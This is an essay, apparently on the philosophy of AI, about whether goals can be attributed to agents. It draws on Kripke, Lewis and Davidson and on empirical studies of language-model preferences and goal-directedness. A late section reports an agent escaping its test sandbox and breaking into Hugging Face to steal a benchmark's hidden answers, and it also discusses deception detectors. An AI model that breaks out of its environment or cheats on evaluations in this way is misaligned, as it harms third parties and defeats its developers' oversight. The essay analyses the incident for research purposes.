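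She therefore needs to state the range of situations before she looks. She could claim, for example, that in any row of up to a hundred cells, wherever the charger is, the agent will take the shortest route to it. That claim could easily be false. But she can check only some of those rows, and other goals will predict the same behavior in every row she checks and different behavior in the rest, much as in the rule-following puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Researchers who test language models on held-out situations also have to decide how different those situations should be.

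Grace suggests in a footnote that something inside a system might count as a preference if it tends to favor certain outcomes "across a range of circumstances." In the comments, Richard Ngo objects that this again defines preferences by behavior, which leaves the definition open to Shah's original argument. He is right if an observer can choose the outcomes and circumstances to fit what the system did. But if the observer has to name both beforehand, most systems will not favor most outcomes, so finding one that favors the named outcomes is informative.

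A system that acts appropriately in a wider range of situations also fits fewer possible goals. Dennett points out that the control mechanism of a simple thermostat could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about the device itself ties its goal to temperature. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognize shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December. It also learns to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and to check the weather stripping. Each addition lets it act appropriately in more situations and makes it harder to find another job the same device could do. Dennett thinks we eventually reach systems for which only one interpretation is left in practice, although others always remain possible in principle.

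## What do the rule-following paradox and radical interpretation add?

Dennett holds that rival interpretations always remain possible in principle. Since the 1960s, philosophers of language have argued about whether one of two such accounts of what someone means or wants is still the true one if both fit everything she does.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke gave this question its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presented the argument as one that struck him in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, not as his own view, so philosophers attribute it to "Kripke's Wittgenstein."

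Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, describes someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A skeptic asks how she knows that she meant addition by "+" in the past. Perhaps she meant *quus*, which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit quus as well as plus, so if she wants to go on as before, perhaps she should say 5.

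She can't reply that she had settled this case in advance, because she had never thought about it. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke's remark that he gave himself only finitely many examples of the function he had in mind. Nor can she reply that adding means counting two heaps of marbles together, because the skeptic will ask whether "count" used to mean something that agrees with counting only for small heaps. The skeptic claims that no fact about her past behavior or thoughts makes it true that she meant plus, not that she lacks proof of what she meant.

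A quus-like goal is easy to invent. Suppose the seeker has never been in a row of more than a hundred cells. It may want to be at the right end of its row, or it may want to be at the right end of rows of up to a hundred cells and at the left end of longer ones.

### What she would have said

The obvious answer is that she would have said 125 if anyone had asked. On this dispositional view, to mean plus is to be disposed to answer with the sum. The same answer can be given for the seeker, because a policy covers situations that the agent never meets. If the seeker would go right in a row of 101 cells, it doesn't have the quus-like goal.

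The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists three objections to the dispositional view, one of which is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before she finished reading them, so she isn't disposed to give their sum, and a function that matches addition only up to that point fits her dispositions just as well. A defender of the view may say that she would give the sum if she had a larger brain and a longer life. Kripke replies that nobody knows what a person with a vastly enlarged brain would say, and that if we stipulate that she would still carry out her intention to add, we assume what we set out to explain.

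The seeker has the same limits. If its battery lasts a thousand steps and we put it in the middle of a row of a million cells, it will stop far short of the end. It would presumably reach the end with a bigger battery, but it would also go somewhere else with a different controller. To treat the battery as an obstacle and the controller as part of its goal, we already need some idea of what that goal is.

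Another objection is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry still means plus and gets some sums wrong. If her dispositions defined what she meant, she would mean some other function and compute it perfectly. The indicator utility function raises the same problem for goals, because it treats whatever the agent is disposed to do as its goal. An agent that heads for a target but makes the wrong move in five cells out of a hundred would then count as making no mistakes.

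The remaining objection is that meaning "plus" concerns what she *should* answer, while a disposition concerns only what she will answer. This objection matters less for goals, at least to a forecaster, who wants to know where the seeker will go, whether or not it ought to go there. It matters more to someone who wants to help the seeker, because he has to know which of its moves are failures.

### Would the simpler hypothesis be true?

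Kripke argues that we can't answer the skeptic by pointing out that plus is simpler than quus. Simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses only if they are about something, and the skeptic claims that no fact makes either hypothesis true. On the skeptic's view, even an omniscient being, who sees all the facts and so doesn't need simplicity, would find no fact that the speaker meant plus.

This objection has much less force when two goals predict different behavior. There is a fact about what the seeker would do in a row of 101 cells. An observer who expects it to go right because that is the simpler hypothesis is using simplicity as scientists ordinarily do, and she can also test her prediction by building the row. Plus and quus also predict different behavior, since they give different answers to 68 + 57, but the skeptic's problem comes from asking which one someone meant before anyone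 had tried that sum.

Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs agree with the intended pair about every possible move, so no experiment on behavior can separate them, whereas Kripke's rival rules for addition give different answers to some sums. If the intended pair's description is a few bits shorter, we should ask, as Kripke would, what the difference in length would be evidence of.

The vacuity objection is about behavior, and Shah allows that looking inside a system might reveal a goal. Kripke's skeptic grants every fact about a person's inner life and argues that none of them settles which rule she is following, because a formula in her head also needs interpreting. So someone who accepts the vacuity objection can still believe in real goals, but the skeptic's argument, if it works, would rule them out altogether.

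Kripke's Wittgenstein defends talk of meaning with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls a "sceptical solution." People may say that a child means plus once her answers agree with theirs often enough. This practice is useful even though no fact about the child, considered alone, makes the statement true.

### Interpreting from scratch

W. V. Quine had reached a related conclusion in 1960 by imagining a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai." The linguist writes down "rabbit," but the word might mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the history of a rabbit." Pointing doesn't help, because whenever one of these is present, so are the others. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one doesn't help either, because the linguist has to translate "the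 same as" too, and could render it "part of the same rabbit as." The linguist can always balance an odd translation of one word with an odd translation of another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* discusses this as the "inscrutability of reference."

Donald Davidson extended the problem from words to beliefs. An interpreter who knows that a speaker accepts a sentence as true could work out her belief from the sentence's meaning, or the meaning from her belief, but starts out knowing neither. Davidson therefore asks the interpreter to follow the principle of charity and assume that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into two principles, correspondence and coherence. Davidson wanted an interpretation that makes the speaker "a believer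 of truths, and a lover of the good," by the interpreter's own standards.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, quotes that phrase while working on a larger problem. Suppose we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the state of each particle in his body, and what would cause what. Lewis wanted to know how these facts *make it the case* that Karl believes, wants and means one thing rather than another. He wasn't asking how anyone could find out.

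He proposed six constraints. Four of them mainly connect Karl's attitudes with his language. For example, if "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should normally want to avoid saying it when there is no lion. The other two bear directly on goals:

- **Rationalization:** Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for the way his body moves. Of the things he could do, the one he does should have the highest expected utility.
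- **Charity:** Karl should believe and want what he ought to. Lewis improves on the crude version, in which Karl simply agrees with us. Karl should have the beliefs that we would have reached from his evidence, including the mistakes, and his desires should come from basic values roughly like ours.

The principle of rationalization alone is close to the claim that Karl maximizes some utility function, so the vacuity objection applies to it. Most of the constraint on which beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl therefore has to come from the principle of charity.

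### A saucer of mud

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) considers someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. We would ask what he wants it for, and he might say that he likes the smell or needs it for a garden. If he answers that he just wants it and sees nothing good about it, we no longer understand what he is telling us. *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes her requirement that a person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good." He can be wrong about whether the mud has the good feature he sees in it, but that feature has to be a real kind of good.

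Fit with behavior imposes no such requirement. Suppose Karl walks to a café every morning and drinks a cup of coffee. He may want coffee and believe the café serves it. Or he may want a saucer of mud and believe the café serves mud in saucers that look like cups. In that case, he walks past the mud in his garden because he takes it for coffee, which he dislikes. His absurd beliefs compensate for his absurd desire, so he behaves just as he would if he wanted coffee and believed the café served it.

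The degenerate pairs relied on a bad or peculiar planner. Here both Karls plan perfectly, so assuming that an agent is rational doesn't remove the problem. An observer can still attribute different desires to the agent and explain the same behavior by adjusting the beliefs they attribute to it.

Lewis could exclude this pair by looking at what causes Karl's beliefs. If coffee in front of Karl's eyes typically causes a certain state in him, that state is a good candidate for the belief that there is coffee in front of him. But in 1983 Lewis showed that this still allows absurd pairs that differ only on matters Karl's evidence doesn't settle. Suppose we group possible worlds so that Karl has the same evidence and behaves the same way throughout his life in every world in a group. His choices depend only on the total probability he gives each group and the probability-weighted average value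 of its worlds. We can therefore swap both the probabilities and the values of any two worlds in a group without changing what he does.

For example, suppose Karl sends money to a distant charity and will never learn what became of it.

| What happens to the money | Ordinary Karl | Perverse Karl |
|---|---|---|
| It feeds hungry children | probability 0.9, value 10 | probability 0.1, value 0 |
| Someone steals it | probability 0.1, value 0 | probability 0.9, value 10 |

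Sending the money has an expected value of 9 for both Karls, so both send it if keeping it is worth 5. The perverse Karl is nearly sure that a thief will get it and hopes that one does. We can't tell the two apart by asking what Karl would do if he *did* hear about a theft, because the worlds in which he hears about one belong to a different group, which the exchange doesn't change.

### Contents that are easier to have

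Lewis concluded that interpretation needs limits on what people can be said to believe and want. Two basic desires might fit everything Karl ever does. One is for a long life. The other is for a long life unless he was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life lasting an even number of weeks. An interpreter should presume that Karl has the first desire, because it involves properties that are more natural.

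A property is natural, in David Lewis's sense, if it makes the things that have it genuinely alike. Having a certain electric charge is a perfectly natural property. Being green is much less natural, but still more natural than being grue, which on one common definition means being green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*, Lewis used these degrees of naturalness to explain why some things are more eligible than others to be what we think and talk about.

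He applied this to Kripke's puzzle. Cases of adding resemble one another more than cases of quadding do, because the definition of quus contains an "otherwise." If nothing about a person favors either meaning, she means plus by default. She could intend to quadd, but she would have to say or think something that fits quus but not plus.

This gives Lewis a reply to Kripke's objection about simplicity. For Lewis, wanting something consists partly in that desire belonging to the interpretation that does best on all the constraints, including naturalness. So there is a fact for the hypotheses to be about, and the preference for natural contents helps constitute it rather than being evidence of a separate fact about what the person meant.

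It also suggests which languages might count as "reasonable" for measuring description length, a question that Armstrong and Mindermann left open. Lewis faced a similar problem in his account of the laws of nature. Any theory, however long, can be restated as one short axiom if we invent a predicate that applies to things only in worlds where the theory is true. Lewis proposed comparing theories only after writing them in terms of perfectly natural properties.

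That remedy works better for physics than for interpreting Karl. Definitions of "coffee" and "promise" in terms of charge and mass would be enormously long, and it isn't clear that the sensible candidates would still be shorter than the silly ones. J. Robert G. Williams considers several responses in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, including a "parochial" standard of eligibility. But if the standard depends on the interpreters' own concepts, interpreters with different concepts may find different goals in the same system.

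Naturalness doesn't help interpret the donor. "The money feeds children" and "someone steals the money" are about equally natural, and both Karls have attitudes to both propositions. The case against the perverse Karl is that his beliefs are unreasonable given his evidence and his desires are nasty. To exclude him, an interpreter has to rely on charity about what people value.

### Can decision theory remove the indeterminacy?

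Lewis and Davidson both hoped that decision theory would supply much of what an interpreter needs. A representation theorem shows that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, one can deduce probabilities and utilities that fit those preferences. If the person's beliefs and desires just are those probabilities and utilities, an interpreter could calculate them from the person's choices.

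Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, argue that no existing theorem can do this. The theorem that Lewis and Davidson relied on belongs to Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, whose axioms are fairly undemanding. In that theory, preferences determine only the *product* of an event's probability and its utility, so an interpreter can raise one and lower the other. Suppose that Karla, the subject of their paper, is thinking about her job:

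| Event | First interpretation | Second interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | probability 0.30, utility 1 | probability 0.45, utility 0.67 |
| No change | probability 0.40, utility 0 | probability 0.40, utility 0 |
| Dismissal | probability 0.30, utility −1 | probability 0.15, utility −2 |

The products of probability and utility are 0.3, 0 and −0.3 in both columns. Both columns also rank every combination of outcomes, such as "promotion or no change," in the same order. The utility of a combination is the sum of its products divided by the sum of its probabilities. Yet the first Karla thinks no change is more likely than promotion, while the second thinks the opposite. The second is also more hopeful and dreads dismissal more.

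An interpreter might try to learn what someone believes by offering her a choice between a prize if she is promoted and the same prize if nothing changes. Her choice shows which she thinks is more likely only if the prize is worth the same to her in both cases. Leonard Savage's theory ensures this by assuming that for every consequence there is an act that brings it about whatever happens. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that many such acts are impossible. Even a weaker version that assumes only two such acts requires one that has the same result whether or not a meteorite kills everybody. Ordinary people might have no beliefs or desires if having them depended on having preferences about such acts.

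Other theorists give the interpreter extra information. James Joyce adds facts about which of two propositions Karla is more confident in, but the interpreter was supposed to deduce such facts. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer." Nobody can set up a choice that reveals which conditional she would prefer to be true, though they could offer her a choice between the two meals.

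So each theorem leaves Karla's beliefs open, demands too much of her, or requires information that her physical behavior doesn't provide. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson call the prospects bleak, though they don't claim that every possible theorem must fail. Elliott likewise argues in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* that choices radically underdetermine beliefs and desires. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also point out that naturalness can't determine which probabilities are Karla's, since neither set is more natural than the other.

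Lewis might answer that charity can decide between the two interpretations of Karla. If about 30% of people in her position get promoted and she knows it, the first interpretation makes her more reasonable. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that the interpreter would first have to know how she understood her evidence and what she believed before she had any. This is a serious difficulty for an interpreter who starts with choices alone, but less clearly one for Lewis, whose favored method applies charity and rationalization together from the beginning and takes Karla's history of evidence from the physical facts.

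### Bubbles

Williams gives his own example of an absurd interpretation that fits an agent's behavior. In this "bubble" interpretation, which Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe in a footnote, the agent gives very little probability to anything outside her immediate surroundings and doesn't care what happens there. If she posts a birthday card to her sister, she wants the card to drop through a slot and has no interest in her sister. An interpreter can choose her local beliefs and desires so that every movement she makes is rational according to decision theory.

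The bubble interpretation resembles the indicator utility function because both replace an aim in the wider world with the movements that would serve it. Williams's remedy is to choose the interpretation that makes the agent most *substantively* rational, meaning most responsive to her reasons and not merely consistent. The agent's evidence gives her every reason to believe in a world beyond the mailbox, and a sister is a better thing to care about than a slot, so the bubble interpretation is worse. The same standard excludes interpretations on which someone desires mud or a man hopes his donation will be stolen.

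Hattiangadi has argued elsewhere that this still leaves an agent's beliefs and desires underdetermined. The standard also works less well for agents whose values differ from ours. Most people care about their sisters, so an interpreter who presumes this will usually be right. If an agent had arrived at strange values by an unfamiliar route, the same presumption would make it look more like us than it is. Lewis partly allows for this by letting Karl's training affect his values and saying that charity should then apply less strictly. But the less strictly charity applies, the fewer absurd interpretations it rules out.

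### Is there a fact about the goal?

If two interpretations satisfy every constraint anyone can think of equally well, one could conclude that there is no fact about which is right. Davidson sometimes said this about meaning and thought it harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. That comparison only works for interpretations that differ just in notation, whereas the rival interpretations of the seeker call for opposite kinds of help. If there is no fact about what the seeker wants, then neither kind of help is what it wants.

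Lewis thought that the best interpretation of Karl determines what his attitudes are. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he adds that it must be the best interpretation for Karl's whole kind, and he gives the example of a mass-produced pocket calculator. In that model, a certain hardware state means that a particular number is stored in register 17. The state still means this in a defective calculator where it has unusual effects, because that is what it means in the model generally. In the same way, a seeker built with two wires crossed could want the right end while walking to the left. Lewis's view therefore allows for mistakes, which the dispositional view could not do. But someone has to say which kind a system belongs to. Lewis also accepts that where several interpretations tie for best, Karl's attitudes are to that extent indeterminate.

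He didn't expect serious ties between interpretations. He wrote that if anyone proved to him that two quite different interpretations satisfied all the known constraints perfectly, he would conclude that some constraint was still missing. He called this a credo, admitting that it was a statement of faith. It is also hard to refute, because every counterexample becomes a reason to look for another constraint.

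Another view is that the goal is an inner state. Lewis (1994) holds in *Reduction of Mind* that a mental state is whatever state plays a certain causal role, and that science has to find out which state that is. In people it is presumably a pattern of brain activity, and he mentions that artificial intelligences might have quite different states in the same role. A completely paralyzed person can therefore have a rich mental life with no disposition to behave in any way, and an interpreter who relied only on behavior would miss that mental life.

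Lewis combined this with his view about interpretation. The desire is a real state inside Karl that causes him to move, and the best interpretation of his kind determines what the desire is for. The combination seems more promising than either view alone. Finding an inner state that drives the seeker's movements would show that the state isn't the observer's invention, but we would still need a reason to read it as "reach the right end" rather than "avoid the left end."

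### Solving for a machine's desires

Lewis's question about Karl was philosophical, and he remarked that a real-life interpreter wouldn't have all the physical facts. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) notes that people can get much closer to complete information about AI systems. Researchers can record a neural network's structure, weights and activity, and test what it would do under other conditions. He therefore restates Lewis's problem as solving for a system's propositional attitudes given the computational facts about it and the relevant facts about its surroundings. Propositional attitudes are attitudes, such as belief and desire, toward something that could be true or false.

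Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a long-term aim. A thought log would list a system's attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move wins, then the goal of making that move. Chalmers stresses that the log must record the attitude as well as its content, because a system that represents a war may believe that one has broken out or may be trying to start one. To avoid arguing about whether machines have minds, he allows "generalized" attitudes, so that even a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees.

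According to Chalmers, theories of what gives an inner state its content mostly rely on two principles. The information principle assigns content based on a state's causes, so a state that occurs when cats are present probably represents cats. Under the use principle, which is based on effects, a system desires something, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. The use principle is close to Lewis's rationalization constraint, and Chalmers accepts that use-based theories often leave the content indeterminate.

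The methods researchers had by early 2025 worked better for beliefs than for goals. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello. They then trained probes, small classifiers that take the network's internal activity as input, to identify which squares held black or white pieces. When they altered the activity so that a probe would classify a black piece as white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the network represents the board and uses the representation.

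The researchers could train those probes because they knew where the pieces were. To train a probe for goals the same way, they would need systems whose goals they already knew. Chalmers says it is not obvious how to extend the method to goals without independent information about them.

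## What do goal claims about language models predict?

Researchers could train a probe for goals using labels taken from a system's own choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this with language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, fitted a utility function to each model's answers, and trained probes to read those utilities from the internal activity of some of the models. They concluded that large models have coherent values, some of them alarming. GPT-4o, for example, seemed willing to give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

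Some utility function was bound to fit the models' answers. Whether we learn anything from the one Mazeika and colleagues fitted depends on what they specified before testing it and on whether it could have failed the test.

### Predicting the next choice

The outcomes were 500 short sentences, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Mazeika and colleagues showed a model two outcomes at a time and told it to reply only "A" or "B." They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because a model may answer the same question differently each time.

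Their utility function allows for this variation. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a given number. If a kayak averages 1.2 and a horse 0.2, and each has a variance of 0.5, that number is 1, and the model should choose the kayak 84% of the time.

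The function contains 1,000 numbers, two for each outcome, and makes a prediction for each of the 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues fitted it to some pairs and tested it on others. An indicator utility function for the recorded answers could not be tested this way, because it assigns nothing to unasked questions. Utilities over outcomes do predict answers to those questions. For example, if a model usually takes the kayak over the horse and the horse over $10, they predict that it will usually take the kayak over $10. If the models had answered at random, the fitted function would have been right on about half of the held-out pairs.

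For large models it did much better than that, and its accuracy rose steadily with scale. Circular preferences also became rarer. A model that chose at random between each pair of outcomes would have circular preferences in a quarter of all trios, but the largest models had them in less than 1%.

The result also holds for newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven of them and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Many of the outcomes were numbers of lives saved, such as 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people from a named country, so a simple preference for larger numbers may account for some of this accuracy. But accuracy was still 92.1% for policy proposals, which don't specify a number of lives.

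Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested a similar claim in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and found it false. They asked language models to judge how much a person would pay for various things. Someone who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should be willing to pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. The models' judgments broke rules like this one, and Ford and colleagues concluded that no single utility function could summarize the judgments faithfully.

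The fact that a utility function fits a model's own choices is therefore informative, but the function predicts only which letter the model will choose when asked the same kind of question about the same outcomes. The model's ranking of those outcomes also depends on whom it is answering as. Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various politicians. Its ranking as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its ranking as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with its ranking as Donald Trump. One model can produce very different rankings, so a claim about the model's values has to specify which prompts it covers.

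### Changing the question

A ranking would be of little use if it depended on the exact wording of the questions, so Mazeika and colleagues varied the prompts they gave to GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, relabeled the options, and put the questions after long records of programming work. The rankings stayed highly correlated across all these changes.

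The order of the options mattered more. When GPT-4o had no clear favorite, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome was listed first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B." Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the models express indifference when forced to choose. They averaged the answers over both orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, and utilities fitted to the averaged answers predicted held-out choices better.

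That supports the averaging, but it doesn't show that the models were indifferent. A model might also always answer "A" because it couldn't compare the two outcomes at all, or because its slight preference was weaker than its habit of choosing the first option. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, object more generally that forced choices between two options mix genuine preferences with other influences. One way to check for indifference is to improve one outcome slightly, as with the extra dollar for the Fabergé egg.

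Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a similar test in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. They then had 16 model configurations compare all seven versions with 30 other outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer a better version of A to B, so its rate of choosing A should never fall as A improves. On average, this held in only 59.5% of cases. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome, they chose the better one about 97% of the time.

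This is a harder test than predicting held-out pairs, because the improved outcomes are new. But the 59.5% is difficult to interpret. A single small dip in the seven rates counts as a failure, even if the rates otherwise rise smoothly. Yet a model that ignores the improvements can pass, because its rates never fall. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.1% with reasoning turned on, but its choices also responded unusually little to the improvements. Ajayi and colleagues addressed the first problem by testing whether the version of an outcome helped predict held-out choices, and it did for about 95% of the outcomes. The models therefore respond to how good an outcome is, though less consistently than a single ranking would require.

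Ajayi and colleagues also found no clear improvement with scale. With reasoning turned off, the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Turning reasoning on raised all three scores by 17 to 33 percentage points. Three related models are too few to refute a trend across 23, especially since developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge. But the results suggest the trend may depend on the test.

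### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

People usually expect a goal to affect more than answers to questions about it. Zhou and Ackerman therefore asked their seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. The prompt described a competition and promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other language models judged which piece was better, without knowing what the sponsor had promised. If the models' utilities motivated them, the pieces written for preferred outcomes should have won more often.

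| First version compared with second | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for a strong effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" or "a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could have written better and that the judges would have noticed. Even promising to save 1,000 lives did not lead to better work than promising nothing.

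Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the measured preferences don't act as incentives. This seems right for these tasks, but the preferences may still affect other behavior. A conscientious translator may do equally careful work for every client and still care which charity gets her donation. The models may also have treated the sponsor as possibly fictional. However, they wrote worse when success would fund something harmful. Those outcomes would presumably rank very low in their preferences, so the ranking might predict behavior at its extreme lower end.

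Preferences do carry over in some other settings. Zhou and Ackerman report that *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to preference questions with their choices in strategic games. Every model seemed to care a lot about the environment when answering the questions but much less when playing the games, so a forecast of its play based on its answers would have overestimated that concern.

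### Ability and effort

Another approach is to give a model a goal and measure how hard it tries to achieve it. Poor results alone don't show a lack of effort, because the model may not be capable of better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's score with the score its own abilities should allow:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (achievable score − random score).

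In one test of goal-directedness, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, chosen from a larger set. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimeters high, and the model can measure them any number of times, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. If there are five blocks to choose from, two random ones make a tower of 15 centimeters on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5. Suppose that when a model's only task is to measure the blocks, its measurements are accurate enough to pick towers averaging 17 centimeters. If the towers it builds in the full task average only 16, its goal-directedness is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

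Everitt and colleagues chose the goal, the scoring and the separate tests of ability themselves, so nobody could fit the goal to the behavior afterwards. A model that used its abilities fully would score about 1, even if those abilities were weak. Most of the eight models they tested in early 2025 scored lower on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1.

Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably take more readings, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any. Three of its five readings were above 10 centimeters, which is taller than any block could be. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed below what its abilities allowed.

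The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so a model's score on one task helps predict its rank on another. Maximum entropy goal-directedness can't separate effort from ability in this way, because it gives a clumsy agent a low score however hard it tries. But Everitt and colleagues measure only how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions. They point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early might be pursuing that goal very well.

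### A map inside the model

The study by Arghal and colleagues, first released in February 2026, combines behavioral and internal evidence. Its agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a grid 7 to 15 squares wide and had to reach a marked square one move at a time. A search program worked out the best moves beforehand.

If the agent was trying to reach the marked square, rotating the map, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal shouldn't have mattered. None of these changes made a significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

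Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves took it toward the key. The claim that the agent wants to reach the marked square doesn't predict this. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

Some mistakes might also occur because the model represents the map incorrectly. To check, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity before it began reasoning about its move. The probes identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map.

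About 87% of the moves were optimal on the real map, more than on the reconstructed one, so the reconstruction was the worse predictor overall. It was more useful for explaining mistakes, because about 58% of the moves that were not optimal on the real map were optimal on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches must be coincidences, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open area. Arghal and colleagues could explain more moves by allowing up to ten candidate positions for the agent and the goal. But if a move only has to suit one candidate, adding more makes almost any move look sensible.

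The experiments haven't yet shown that the agent uses the map the probes found. Replacing the model's internal activity changed its moves only when all the layers were altered at once. The evidence for the Othello network is stronger, because editing its internal representation of the board changed its moves.

### Did the agent go rogue?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks, that measures whether models can exploit known software flaws. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an agent powered by the models escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, to get the benchmark's hidden answers. Headlines called the agent "rogue." The cybersecurity researcher Alan Woodward disagreed,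 arguing that it had done what OpenAI asked, but had cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thought the word fitted behavior so far from what OpenAI had intended, though he didn't mean that the agent had malicious goals of its own.

"It pursued the assigned benchmark" could refer to two goals. Stolen answers would help an agent that wanted a high score, but not one that wanted to solve the tasks. The break-in is evidence that the agent wanted a high score, much as running past the coin was evidence about the CoinRun agents' goal. If the agent did want a high score, it should go wherever the answers are, ignore what doesn't help it get them, and work on the tasks if it can't reach any answers. Hugging Face first disclosed that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that the company had found no sign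 that it had altered any public models. This is consistent with wanting a high score, but it is weak evidence because credentials are useful for almost any purpose.

If "rogue" means that the agent had a hostile goal of its own, it should have kept going after it had the answers, or broken into systems unrelated to the test. The word predicts little about what the agent would do in those systems until someone names the goal. In Hobbhahn's sense, "rogue" is compatible with wanting a high score. That sense is also useful to anyone designing the next test, because it implies that such an agent will ignore limits its developers took for granted.

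Levine also writes that hundreds of agents took on the goal of hacking Hugging Face after another AI agent gave it to them, which complicates both descriptions. Those agents might have attacked any site they were told to, whether or not it held answers. Researchers could test this by repeating the episode in a sealed copy of the network, giving some agents different instructions and removing the answers for others. The descriptions in the press all came after the event, so none has yet passed such a test.

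### Beliefs and goals together

The agent may have known that it was breaking into a real company and not cared, or it may have believed that everything it could reach was part of the exercise. It could have taken the same steps either way, but we would expect only a mistaken agent to stop once someone convinced it that the company was real.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes the same problem for researchers who want to detect lies. To test a detector, they need examples of a model trying to make someone believe something false. If a model states a falsehood, it may know the truth and want to mislead, or the prompt may have changed what it believes, so that the statement is honest. Labeling the example requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals. Smith and colleagues think such labeling is difficult at best, and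 that for current language models the facts may not determine which claims are right.

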